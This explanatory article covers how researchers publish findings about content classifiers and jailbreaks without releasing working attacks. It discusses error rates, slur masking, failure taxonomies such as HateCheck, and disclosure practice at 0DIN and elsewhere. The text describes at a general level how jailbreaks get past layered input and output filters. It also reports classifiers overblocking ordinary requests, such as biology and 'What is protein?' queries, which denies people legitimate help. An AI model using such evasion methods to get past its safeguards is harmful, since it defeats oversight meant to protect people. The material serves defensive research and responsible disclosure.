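# Publishing security findings about content classifiers without releasing working attacks

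## What a finding about a content classifier contains

A content classifier is a program that scores text, images or other material and uses the score to block it, flag it for a person to check, or let it pass. Social media platforms use classifiers against hate speech and abuse. Companies that run AI chatbots use them to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and answers that would give such help. All classifiers make mistakes, and a determined user can provoke some of them. Researchers who discover how must decide what to publish. A full account lets other scientists check the work and lets the public judge the system, but it may also show others how to get past the classifier. Researchers usually compromise by publishing their method of study, the kinds of failure and the success rates, while replacing some letters of slurs with symbols and withholding the exact inputs that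 work.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a chess forum bans posts about gardening. It installs a filter that scores each post between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that more closely resemble the gardening posts it was trained on. The forum blocks every post that scores at or above a threshold of 0.5. One day, users submit 1,000 posts, 100 of them about gardening. The filter blocks 80 of the gardening posts and misses 20, which are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 20/100, or 20%. It also blocks 18 of the 900 chess posts, perhaps because they mention planting a knight on the fifth rank. These are false positives, so the false positive rate is 18/900, or 2%.

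If the forum lowered the threshold to 0.3, the filter might catch 92 gardening posts and block 63 chess posts. Misses would fall to 8%, false alarms would rise to 7%, and about two in five blocked posts (63 of 155) would be blocked by mistake. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the forum needs a filter that better separates gardening posts from chess posts.

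*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of a model on 4,000 reader comments, 316 of them toxic. The model missed 120 of the toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the harmless ones (about 3%). Its overall accuracy was 94%, which almost completely hides the high miss rate because so few of the comments were toxic. The paper takes the near-equal error counts as a sign that the model leans neither way, but the model was far more likely to miss a toxic comment than to flag a harmless one.

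The threshold is often chosen by habit. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists 0.5 as the usual cut for two open classifiers and 0.6 for two others. The scores also have no fixed meaning. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, roughly rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 in 100 such comments are toxic, or that the comment is worse than one at 0.6. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample that was half toxic and half not, which no real forum resembles, and many studies that used the scores never reported their threshold. A failure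 rate for such a service means little unless it is reported with the threshold.

### Platforms and chatbots

Perspective belongs to the older family of content classifiers, which moderates what people write to each other. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial services of this kind, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All five missed implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without using a slur, and wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred) and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Classifiers of this kind make many of these errors because they rely on which words appear. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, and found that nearly 73% of its false positives on one test set contained profanity.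 *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, averaged across languages, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but aimed at no protected group.

The newer family stands around AI chatbots. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the arrangement as a formula:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The inner filter checks the user's prompt, the language model answers it, and the outer filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The model has usually also been trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the system produce what its safeguards are meant to block. This requires the prompt to pass the inner filter and a harmful answer to pass the outer one. Xin and colleagues ran known jailbreaks through several filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected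 by at least one of them. They infer that earlier studies, which attacked the model without filters, may have overstated the danger. This inference is reasonable but limited, because a deployed product does not run every filter that researchers test, and its protection depends on the ones it has.

Chatbot filters face a particular difficulty because harmful and legitimate requests share topics. Errors therefore concentrate around the forbidden subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released input filter designed around this overlap. Before generating any training examples, its developers write down, for each topic, both the assistance to block and the uses to preserve, such as journalism, victim support or legal discussion. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related queries that the model itself had not refused. A later system,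 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of all traffic to a Claude model in a month-long trial. The system had improved, but the first figure is a share of chemistry-related queries, which is more relevant to a chemist, and the second is a share of all traffic.

A developer can choose to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity filters of its model Claude Fable 5. The company deliberately set them to catch many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Erring on this side can produce results that look absurd to outsiders. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the model's release in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model.

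### The layers of a finding

A research team that gets past a classifier knows several things, some of which would help an attacker much more than others. Suppose the gardening filter is called Fencepost, and a company sells it to forums and to the makers of a chess chatbot. A complete finding about Fencepost would have seven layers, from the least useful to the most.

| Layer | In a report on Fencepost |
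|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Some gardening talk gets past a commercial filter. |
| The system | The filter is Fencepost, version 3. |
| The frequency | Of 500 gardening posts that the team submitted, 60 passed. |
| The kinds of input | Most of the 60 describe garden work without naming a plant or a tool. |
| The method | A procedure turns a blocked gardening post into one that passes. |
| The payloads and code | The 60 posts in full, with a program that writes more. |
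| The harmful outputs | The pruning instructions that the chess chatbot gave once the filter had failed. |

Attackers learn almost nothing from the top layer. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), so attackers already assume that a way exists. The name of the system and the frequency help them choose a target, but customers and regulators also need both to hold a company to account. An audit like *Lost in Moderation* would be of little public use if it left its five services unnamed.

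How much the middle layers reveal depends on the filter. Anyone who reads that Fencepost passes posts without plant names can write such a post, so knowing the kind of input is nearly the same as knowing the method. Against a stronger filter, an attacker with the same sort of description might still need weeks of specialist work. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this difference by scoring how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the effort of turning that "recipe" into a working attack.

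The payload is the exact text, image or file that gets past a classifier. For a chatbot, the word also covers the harmful answer that comes back. On a forum, the post that gets through is itself the unwanted content. With a chatbot, the prompt and the answer are separate, and repairing the classifier makes only the prompt useless. Once Fencepost blocks a prompt about pruning roses, that prompt no longer works, but the pruning instructions it produced still do. If the instructions were for a chemical weapon instead, they would be unsafe to publish no matter how much the filter improved.

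People disagree about where to draw the line between what to publish and what to withhold. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) put it low in the table. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work "at a high level" once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has run out. They do not specify how much of the method counts as high-level.

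### Two harms that publication can do

The word "harmful" tends to obscure the difference between printing a slur and printing a payload. A printed slur can hurt readers, especially members of the group it targets. *Lost in Moderation* links hate speech to exclusion, discrimination and violence, and notes that moderators who handle distressing material for as little as $1.80 an hour face severe mental health problems. This evidence concerns platforms and workplaces. Someone who reads one slur in a scientific paper, in quotation marks and after a warning, presumably suffers less, but the harm still comes from exposure, at the moment of reading.

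A payload does harm later, when someone copies it to get past the filter and sends abuse to a target or obtains help with an attack, though the person who reads it may feel nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue against posting a powerful jailbreak on social media because others could use it to gather dangerous information before the developer fixes the vulnerability.

Exposure and misuse therefore need different remedies. An author can reduce exposure by replacing letters with symbols, putting a warning at the front, or moving the examples to an appendix. None of this hinders an attacker, who can easily restore a missing letter, and a payload may contain no offensive word to mask. To limit misuse, the author has to withhold the text, delay it, or give it only to vetted people, but these measures do not help a reader already hurt by a slur in the paper.

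An example often carries only one of the harms. *Lost in Moderation* deliberately prints offensive terms for transparency, but when such a term appears in counter-speech that the services wrongly block, it doesn't help anyone evade them. Conversely, a polite, ordinary prompt can get past a chatbot's safeguards without offending anyone. Implicit hate speech is harder to handle because a sentence can hurt its target and also be one that classifiers miss. It has no slur to mask, so the author must decide whether to print the sentence at all.

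### Why a classifier flaw is not an ordinary bug

Flaws in content classifiers differ from software flaws in ways that matter to publication, though some of the differences are of degree. The rules that computer security has developed over decades for publishing flaws may therefore need changes before they suit classifiers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities in general differ from software flaws at all.

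A classifier flaw is statistical. If ordinary software lets a stranger read the customer database, one demonstration is enough to prove the flaw. But a classifier is expected to make some errors, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out with the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use to anyone, and even thousands of missed emails may call for no more than an update to the training data. The report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get round the filter. This layer of the finding helps the developer most, but it is also among the layers that help an attacker most, which is one reason many researchers report to the developer first and publish later. Proving a classifier flaw also takes more material. To show that Fencepost fails more often than its makers admit, a researcher needs hundreds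 of test posts, so the evidence for the finding is a stock of payloads.

The classifier that a finding describes can also change without notice. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review of Perspective, Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing it, and when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A software bug has a version number attached, but when a classifier runs on a company's own servers, outsiders may be unable to tell which version they tested or to reproduce the failure after a repair.

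Classifier flaws often transfer between systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that failures may carry over from one model to another, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a tool for reporting AI flaws, notes that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers at once. Software bugs also spread through shared components, and the security community has long coordinated repairs among many vendors, but the maintainer of a shared component can issue one patch. Two classifiers may fail on the same input merely because they learned from similar examples. Each developer then has to find its own repair, so a payload may still work on other classifiers after one developer has dealt with it.

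In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts two kinds of attack. In SQL injection, an attacker slips commands into a database through a website form, and programmers can eliminate this flaw by keeping commands and data separate. Language models don't separate the two inside a prompt, so developers can reduce the risk of hidden instructions but may never eliminate it. Content classifiers also have no clean separation to restore, because they estimate the boundary between allowed and forbidden content from examples.

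Sources disagree about how hard this makes a repair. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Evidence from Fable 5 partly supports each side. Within three weeks of the model's release, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said stopped a reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The chess forum made a similar tradeoff when it lowered its threshold, catching 12 more gardening posts but losing 45 more chess posts.

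Better training can undo some of this overblocking. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules describing allowed content and retrained the classifier on them, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. That took until August, and requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

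## Masking slurs and presenting harmful text

Masking a slur, usually with asterisks, lets readers recognise the word without seeing it in full. It reduces exposure to the slur but doesn't prevent misuse. Most sciences don't need masking, since a chemist, for example, can describe a poison without releasing any. But Nozza and Hovy (2022) point out in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* that reporting on abusive language is "almost equivalent to producing it".

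### Whom masking protects

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) identifies three groups that harmful text can hurt during research: the people it describes, the people who work with it, and the people who read about it. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Masking helps some of these groups much more than others.

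Masking slurs benefits readers most. Nozza and Hovy cite research that links taboo words to heightened emotional arousal, and they argue that people who find such words painful, perhaps because strangers have shouted the words at them, should still be able to work on hate speech detection. The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms gives the same reason in its undated policy, *reporting examples*. It is less clear how much distress masking prevents, since neither source measures it, and Nozza and Hovy concede that a masked word still conveys a negative emotion.

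Members of the targeted group can suffer even if they never open the paper, because each repetition of a stereotype may help to spread it. Kirk and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to believe a false headline if they had seen it before. Masking does little to prevent this, because a sentence that calls a whole group stupid still makes that claim when a vowel in its slur is masked. Adding a correction or some context helps more.

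Annotators read posts and label them as abusive or harmless to train a classifier. Kirk and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to abusive posts puts annotators at risk of vicarious trauma, lasting distress caused by other people's suffering. By the time an author masks the examples in a paper, the annotators have already read the originals. Masking the posts before labelling may get in the way, since the hidden word is often what the annotator has to judge. Kirk and colleagues recommend other protections: regular conversations within the team, access to counselling, techniques that need fewer labelled posts, and dummy text for programmers who are still building the software. Researchers in one study of offensive images took turns with the worst material. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) prompt researchers to consider how offensive content might affect the people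 who annotate it.

Nozza and Hovy also argue for masking because scientific papers are freely available online. Developers may copy them into the training data of language models, where a quoted slur can end up far from the discussion that surrounded it. This is probably the weakest argument for masking. They do not estimate how many slurs reach training data this way, and the open web contains far more abuse than scientists quote. Masking ten examples in a paper also keeps very little out of training data if the research team posts the full dataset online.

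### Preview, distance, disclaim, respect

Kirk and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist called HarmCheck, which authors complete as a short written statement. Authors first state who was at risk in the research and how the team protected them. The next four items cover presentation and apply only once the authors have decided that they need an example, because printing none is safest.

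*Preview* means telling readers what is coming. Harmful examples should stay off the first page, and a prominent warning should appear at least a page before them, with further warnings at particular sections or tables if necessary. One study of offensive images blurred them and moved them to an appendix behind a blank page. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that content warnings can reinforce the harm. They think the benefits are likely to outweigh this risk, but they do not test that judgement.

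*Distance* means separating the authors from the words they quote, so that a reader who opens the paper in the middle sees at once that an abusive sentence is a quoted example. Authors can print every example in the same distinctive format, set it in grey type or lay a watermark across it. They can also replace the slur and the name of the group with placeholders, such as [SLUR] and [IDENTITY], which keep the sentence grammatical without aiming it at anyone.

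The third item, *disclaim*, is optional and matters most for misinformation. If a quoted post contains a false claim, authors should say that it is false and correct it, with a reference. They should also say where the post came from, as far as privacy allows. The platform and month may be enough.

*Respect* concerns the people in the data. Authors remove usernames and other identifying details, keep slurs to a minimum, and don't use the abuser's name for a group in their own prose.

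Suppose the makers of Fencepost, the gardening filter, also sell a filter for insults against gardeners, and the rudest word for a gardener on the chess forum is "grubbit". A research team wants to print a post that the filter missed. Its table row might change like this:

| | Example | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | @rosa_k is a grubbit. Gardeners can't learn chess. | Not stated | Passed |
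| After | Quoted post, in grey type: "[USER] is a gr\*bbit. Gardeners can't learn chess." (The second sentence is false: gardeners learn chess as well as anyone.) | Chess forum, March 2026 | Passed |

The team warns a page earlier that the table contains an insult against gardeners. The row still conveys that the filter passed an insult, but it takes up more room and no longer shows exactly what the team submitted.

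The workshop's policy goes further and recommends that authors invent a post with the same wording style, grammar, aggression and meaning as the original. This protects the person who wrote the original from being identified. The policy also warns that authors may, even unintentionally, invent posts that suit their argument, and suggests that they ask colleagues to check. Research on classifiers needs another precaution, because a filter may score the invented post differently from the real one. Authors should run the invented post through the filter as well and print that verdict beside it.

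### How papers mask

Nozza and Hovy surveyed 150 papers from 2021, drawn from three major NLP conferences and the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms. They found that authors usually masked English profanities but tended to leave those in other languages unmasked. The survey can't be used to estimate what share of papers with slurs masked them, because it relied on a search for asterisks and hash signs, which finds papers with masking more easily than papers without it. The search did also find 17 papers with profanities printed in full. The figures in the breakdown by conference add up to 150, but it is unclear what they count, since one label calls them papers and another calls them masked profanities.

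The evidence of inconsistency is stronger, because anyone can check the examples. Authors variously hid the first vowel, two letters, the first letter, or nearly the whole word. In the chess forum's case, a reader might meet gr\*bbit, gr\*\*bit, \*rubbit and g\*\*\*\*\*\* in four papers and take them for different insults. Several papers masked the same word in two ways, or masked one slur and printed another in full. A few added an asterisk without removing a letter, making the word look longer. Authors also disagreed about which words needed masking. Some masked "dumb" and "queer", which are offensive only in certain uses.

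Fewer than 20% of the papers carried a content warning. The warnings appeared before the abstract, after it, in a footnote on the first page or under the table of examples. Most papers with a warning masked nothing, and many authors seem to have treated warnings and masking as alternatives. Nozza and Hovy want both, with the warning in italics at the end of the abstract.

Nozza and Hovy give most weight to a problem that native English speakers may overlook. Language courses do not teach slurs, so a reader who learned English at school may be unable to guess a masked word, and she can't look it up without the missing letters. Some slurs also depend on one country's history and would puzzle a foreigner even in full. Neither Nozza nor Hovy is a native English speaker, and both have had this difficulty. They invite English speakers to try to decipher a masked insult in Danish, German or Italian.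 This weakens the case for heavy masking, which spares readers who know the word but hides the evidence from other readers.

As a remedy, they propose a shared word list and program called PROF, short for Profanity Obfuscation. Each entry gives the full word, a version with only the first vowel masked, the language, the part of speech and a link to the word's meaning, usually in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The program can automatically mask a whole manuscript and can also restore a masked word. PROF started with 203 entries in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The 50 English entries cover 37 different words, because a word that is both a noun and a verb counts twice.

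PROF would solve the problems of inconsistency and lookup for the words it contains. But slang changes quickly, PROF doesn't cover most languages, and authors would have to agree on its masking rule. The workshop's policy has a different rule, which is to replace the middle letters while keeping the word recognisable, and the policy's own examples hide from one to four letters.

### What publishers require

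The survey describes papers from 2021. Since then, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading NLP conferences, has extended its ethical guidance but has not settled how to print a slur. Authors who submit through its reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, must complete a checklist on responsible research. One question is about the steps they took to check their data for offensive content. The accompanying advice adds that such content is "not necessarily bad", for instance when hate speech is the subject of the study. Another question is about the instructions given to annotators, whom researchers should ideally warn about offensive material. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why.

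The checklist, ACL Rolling Review's author guidelines and ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* contain no rule on masking or on content warnings for readers. *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* does advise that a study in which annotators handle hate speech may justify an in-depth ethics review of its safeguards, which about 4% of submissions received in the past. The association's guidance therefore protects annotators more than readers, which is defensible because annotators see far more of the material.

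ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear alongside accepted papers, beginning with that year's EMNLP conference. Readers can now find out whether a team checked its data for offensive content, but teams don't have to explain in the checklist why they masked one word and printed another.

Other publishers give editors more discretion. The Association for Computing Machinery's *Inappropriate Content Policy* reserves the right to require authors to change or remove offensive material before publication. Authors may therefore have to defend the same example under different rules at different publishers.

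### When the spelling is the evidence

Masking can also make a paper less useful as research, because a small difference in spelling may change a classifier's verdict. Nozza and Hovy cite several studies in which language software ignored altered spellings of offensive words or treated them as unknown. If an author alters the spelling again for readers, the paper may no longer show what caused the failure it reports.

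Masking can make different inputs look identical in print. Suppose members of the chess forum write both "grubbit" and "grobbit", and the filter blocks the first but passes the second. Masking the first vowel turns both into gr\*bbit, so the table appears to show the filter both blocking and passing the same word. A third member may have typed gr\*bbit with a literal asterisk. The reader can't tell which of the three inputs got past the filter.

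Placeholders hide even more. If a filter protects one group better than another, a row that reads "I hate [IDENTITY]" removes the detail that explains the error. Emoji are the extreme case. Kirk and colleagues illustrate their checklist with an earlier study of hate expressed with emoji, by Kirk and other co-authors. That study masked the first vowel of slurs and profanities, but an asterisk would have covered an entire emoji and left nothing to recognise.

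The study replaced the names of groups with placeholders in its tables, quoted some examples verbatim in grey type in a short section after a separate warning, and supplied the test material as a dataset. Readers could follow the argument in the masked version, while researchers who wanted to repeat the test could use the exact text. This is the best reply to the objection about precision, provided that each masked row includes the number of the matching dataset entry. Otherwise, readers may be unable to connect the two. The approach also depends on the dataset remaining available. If access is restricted because the entries would help people evade the filter, most readers will have to trust the masked version.

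A lighter solution is to print a word identifier next to gr\*bbit, a code that leads to the full word in a public list such as PROF. Non-native readers could then look the word up, and the paper would still not contain the slur. The code would have to point to an exact spelling. A BabelNet link leads to a meaning, which several words may share, so it can't distinguish "grubbit" from "grobbit". A list compiled from common profanities won't include the unusual spellings that defeat a classifier, so researchers who study such spellings would need to publish their own list or number the entries in their dataset.

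Authors can clear up some of the confusion more simply by stating that the asterisks in their examples are their own unless marked as the original writer's, and by adding a column that says whether the tested spelling was standard. This would not let anyone repeat the test, but it would keep readers from misreading the table.

Masking is also a problem when members of a targeted group have reclaimed a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource* permits some otherwise forbidden words as terms of empowerment or endearment when the intent is clear. *Lost in Moderation* found that commercial classifiers often flag such uses as abuse. If a paper reports this error but masks the reclaimed word, it too presents the word as offensive. Heavy masking can also hide the distinction under study. The n-word and the variant that some Black speakers use among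 themselves differ mainly in their endings, so they look identical when only the first letter is shown. Masking only the first vowel keeps them distinguishable.

Printing reclaimed words in full and masking only the insults would avoid this, but people disagree about which uses are insults. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which annotators who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. They argue that the people who receive the abuse should guide such decisions, and that white researchers should not decide whether the variant of the n-word is offensive. A team that cannot consult members of the group can still lightly mask every occurrence and add a column recording whether the speaker used the word as an insult, as a reclaimed term or in a quotation.

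## Describing failures by category

An attack taxonomy lists the kinds of input on which a classifier fails, but not the inputs themselves. It can make a finding useful even when the researchers withhold every input. A developer who knows only that a filter misses 12% of forbidden posts doesn't know what to repair, and a customer comparing two filters with that same miss rate can't tell whether they miss the same kinds of post.

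Researchers can compare results only if they sort failures in the same way. MLCommons (2026), which runs AI benchmarks, built a taxonomy of jailbreaks and concluded that the choice of categories directly affects what a test covers, how balanced its sample is and how readers can interpret the results. If one team tests a filter mainly with misspelt insults and another mainly with sarcasm, their overall failure rates measure different things.

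### Harm lists and attack lists

A harm list names the content a filter should stop, such as hate speech or help with weapons. For example, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) sorts 32,460 conversations using 15 categories of unsafe content. An attack list names ways to get such content past the filter. On the chess forum, a harm list might contain pruning, composting and pest control, while an attack list might contain misspelt plant names and posts that name no plant at all.

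*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harms and attacks separately. It covers eleven harms and groups attacks into four families, divided into eight categories and 17 mechanisms, with each attack assigned only to its dominant mechanism. The same attack can be used for any harm, so the team gave eight AI models each harmful request first plainly and then disguised by known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, with the largest increases for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. A developer can use the harm list to see which subjects need protection, but needs the attack list to identify the kind of disguise that worked on the model.

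Only the attack list can help someone evade a classifier. The harm list adds little, because anyone who wants instructions for a weapon already knows that chatbots are supposed to refuse. It can still help an attacker choose which system to target if it gives a separate failure rate for each one. Maple and colleagues published their results by harm only as averages over all eight models. Their immediate reason was that they couldn't yet give reliable margins of error, but for indiscriminate weapons they expect to publish nothing more detailed in future either.

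### How HateCheck works

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the model for testing platform filters by category. It is a suite of tests for English hate speech detection and uses functional testing, a software engineering method in which a tester checks one function of a program at a time with inputs whose correct output is known.

The team began with 59 candidate functions, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that filters punish people who quote hate speech to condemn it. The team kept only functions for which it could write sentences with a clear right answer. It dropped humour, for example, because whether a joke is hateful often depends on the reader's values.

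HateCheck has 29 tests in 11 classes. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other 11 tests cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word, and a filter that reacts mainly to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong. The team wrote most sentences as templates with a blank for the name of a group, so that each of seven groups appears equally often. Five annotators judged every sentence. The team then removed the ambiguous sentences and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

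Röttger and colleagues then tested four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Models A and B in the table are research models with the same design, trained on different collections of tweets. Perspective and SiftNinja were commercial services.

| Sentences classified correctly (%) | Model A | Model B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
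| Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it (harmless) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Templates filled in with women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Templates filled in with disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |

Models A and B had almost the same overall score, but A did much worse on sentences about women and B did much worse on sentences about disabled people. They share a design, so the difference probably comes from their training data, and their developers could add examples about the neglected groups. Perspective had the best overall score but the worst score on posts that quote hate to condemn it. SiftNinja got most harmless sentences right because it let nearly everything through.

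A good result on one of these tests proves less than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that it shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and that researchers may overstate what their models can do. Such overstatement is the only misuse they discuss, and they released all the test sentences. Releasing them seems sound because most of the hateful sentences are short, blunt abuse that anyone could write, and the harmless ones offer little to someone trying to evade a filter. Openness has another drawback, which Maple and colleagues raise about jailbreak benchmarks. Developers can train on public test prompts and improve their scores without making their systems more robust.

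### Later tests and audits

Other researchers have mainly extended HateCheck to new languages. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues wrote 36,582 test sentences in ten languages and used them to test a model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Among sentences that condemned hate by referring to it, the model correctly labeled about 64% as non-hateful in Spanish, but only 25% in Portuguese and 10% in Arabic. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied similar tests to a chatbot.

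*SGHateCheck* (2024) adapted the method to Singapore, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted national laws to decide which groups to include, so the Thai tests cover vulnerable workers, and the Philippine and Vietnamese tests cover people living with HIV. Slang was hardest for the models. The paper is less clear about which language was hardest, naming Tagalog in its abstract but singling out Vietnamese in its introduction.

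Hartmann and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Lost in Moderation*, starting from the five services' errors and sorting a sample of them, 928 wrongly flagged posts and 1,086 misses, into categories from earlier research. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags but only 6% of Perspective's. These percentages are shares of each service's errors, so a developer can use them to decide where to start but not to rank the services. They also depend on the coders' judgement, and the coders were unsure about 9% to 18% of the errors, depending on the service.

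A category's name can also mislead readers when different tests use different examples for it. Perspective caught 85% of HateCheck's implicitly hateful sentences in 2020. In the 2024 tests for *Lost in Moderation*, it caught only 25% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. The service, the settings and the sentences had all changed, so the figures don't prove that Perspective got worse. But someone who knew only that it had caught 85% of implicit hate in 2020 would have expected a much better result.

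Naming a category of failure also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. More than three years after HateCheck reported that classifiers wrongly flag posts that challenge hate, such posts still made up 9% of the wrong flags in the Perspective sample.

### One failure at four levels of detail

Suppose the researchers who tested Fencepost look more closely at the 60 gardening posts, out of 500, that got past it. Seventy-five of the 500 described garden work without naming a plant or a tool, and 45 of those (60%) passed. Only 15 of the other 425 (less than 4%) passed. The team could report this failure at any of four levels.

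| What the team publishes | What the developer gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fencepost misses 12% of gardening posts. | A reason to investigate | An estimate of the odds |
| Most of the missed posts mention gardening indirectly. | A part of the training data to examine | A direction to try, with many failures likely |
| Posts that name no plant or tool pass 60% of the time. | Enough to write new examples, retrain the filter and measure the result | Enough to write a post that will probably pass |
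| The 45 posts, in full | The exact failures, for checking the repair | Posts to copy |

The attacker and the developer both gain most at the third level. The full posts save an attacker a few minutes of writing. The developer can use them as a check, but blocking only those 45 posts leaves the weakness in place. The developer also needs harmless posts that resemble them, such as "I pruned my opening repertoire", or the retrained filter may start blocking chess players. The team can print these harmless posts in full at little risk.

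The third level would help an attacker less against a stronger filter. Researchers can also stop between levels. For example, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong names the components of an attack but doesn't explain how they combine. Maple and colleagues publish their taxonomy and the average results for each category of attack, but don't reveal which known attacks they used to represent each category.

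### 0DIN's public summaries

Mozilla's 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, pays researchers for flaws in generative AI systems and publishes some of them in a list. In a March 2026 copy of 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, an entry typically describes a jailbreak that affects several models, outlining in two or three sentences how it works and what kind of restriction it bypasses. The entry also gives a severity label and a score, but it leaves out the prompt.

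These summaries can help a company that has built a chatbot on someone else's model decide what to test. The developer of the affected model can ask for the full report. Some summaries name only a broad style of deception, but others list several parts of the attack in the order the attacker used them. A skilled reader could probably reconstruct a prompt from the most detailed ones.

Delaying publication reduces this risk. Under its terms of October 2026, 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This leaves less common models exposed, and 0DIN makes the judgement alone. A copy of its list from August 2026 had 92 public entries and 767 hidden ones, which customers can see hundreds of days before the public can.

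0DIN uses summaries to keep prompts off its web page, but it does release some prompts elsewhere. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a downloadable version of the list, updated weekly, with a vetted subset that includes the prompts that triggered the failures.

### When a category is riskier than an example

Publishing a category may be less safe than publishing a working input, which is a serious objection to the usual compromise of describing only the category. A single string stops working once the developer blocks it, but the category it came from can supply many more. In HateCheck, for example, only 460 templates produced 3,495 of the original sentences.

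Failure-First, a small independent project whose assessments carry limited weight, quantified the objection by scoring the risk of publishing two parts of its own research on jailbreaks that use images. A taxonomy of eight kinds of attack scored 8 out of 12, while a set of 20 example scenarios scored 5. The score adds up ratings for level of detail, ease of reproduction, range of systems affected and lack of defences. Both items got the same rating for detail, and the taxonomy scored one point higher on each of the other three.

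This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenarios were not polished, working attacks. Tested payloads would presumably have scored higher for detail and ease of reproduction. Five of the eight kinds of attack had already been published with code. Failure-First attributes most of the risk to the other three, for which it explained why each technique worked and how often. The project's advice is also inconsistent, because it recommends telling developers about the taxonomy before publication but later lists the taxonomy among the things it can publish immediately. It would still withhold the operational prompts in the supposedly safer set of scenarios.

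Failure-First follows the usual compromise of publishing categories of failure without working attacks. *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* sums up the project's policy as "patterns, not exploits" and treats taxonomies as suitable for the project's public repository.

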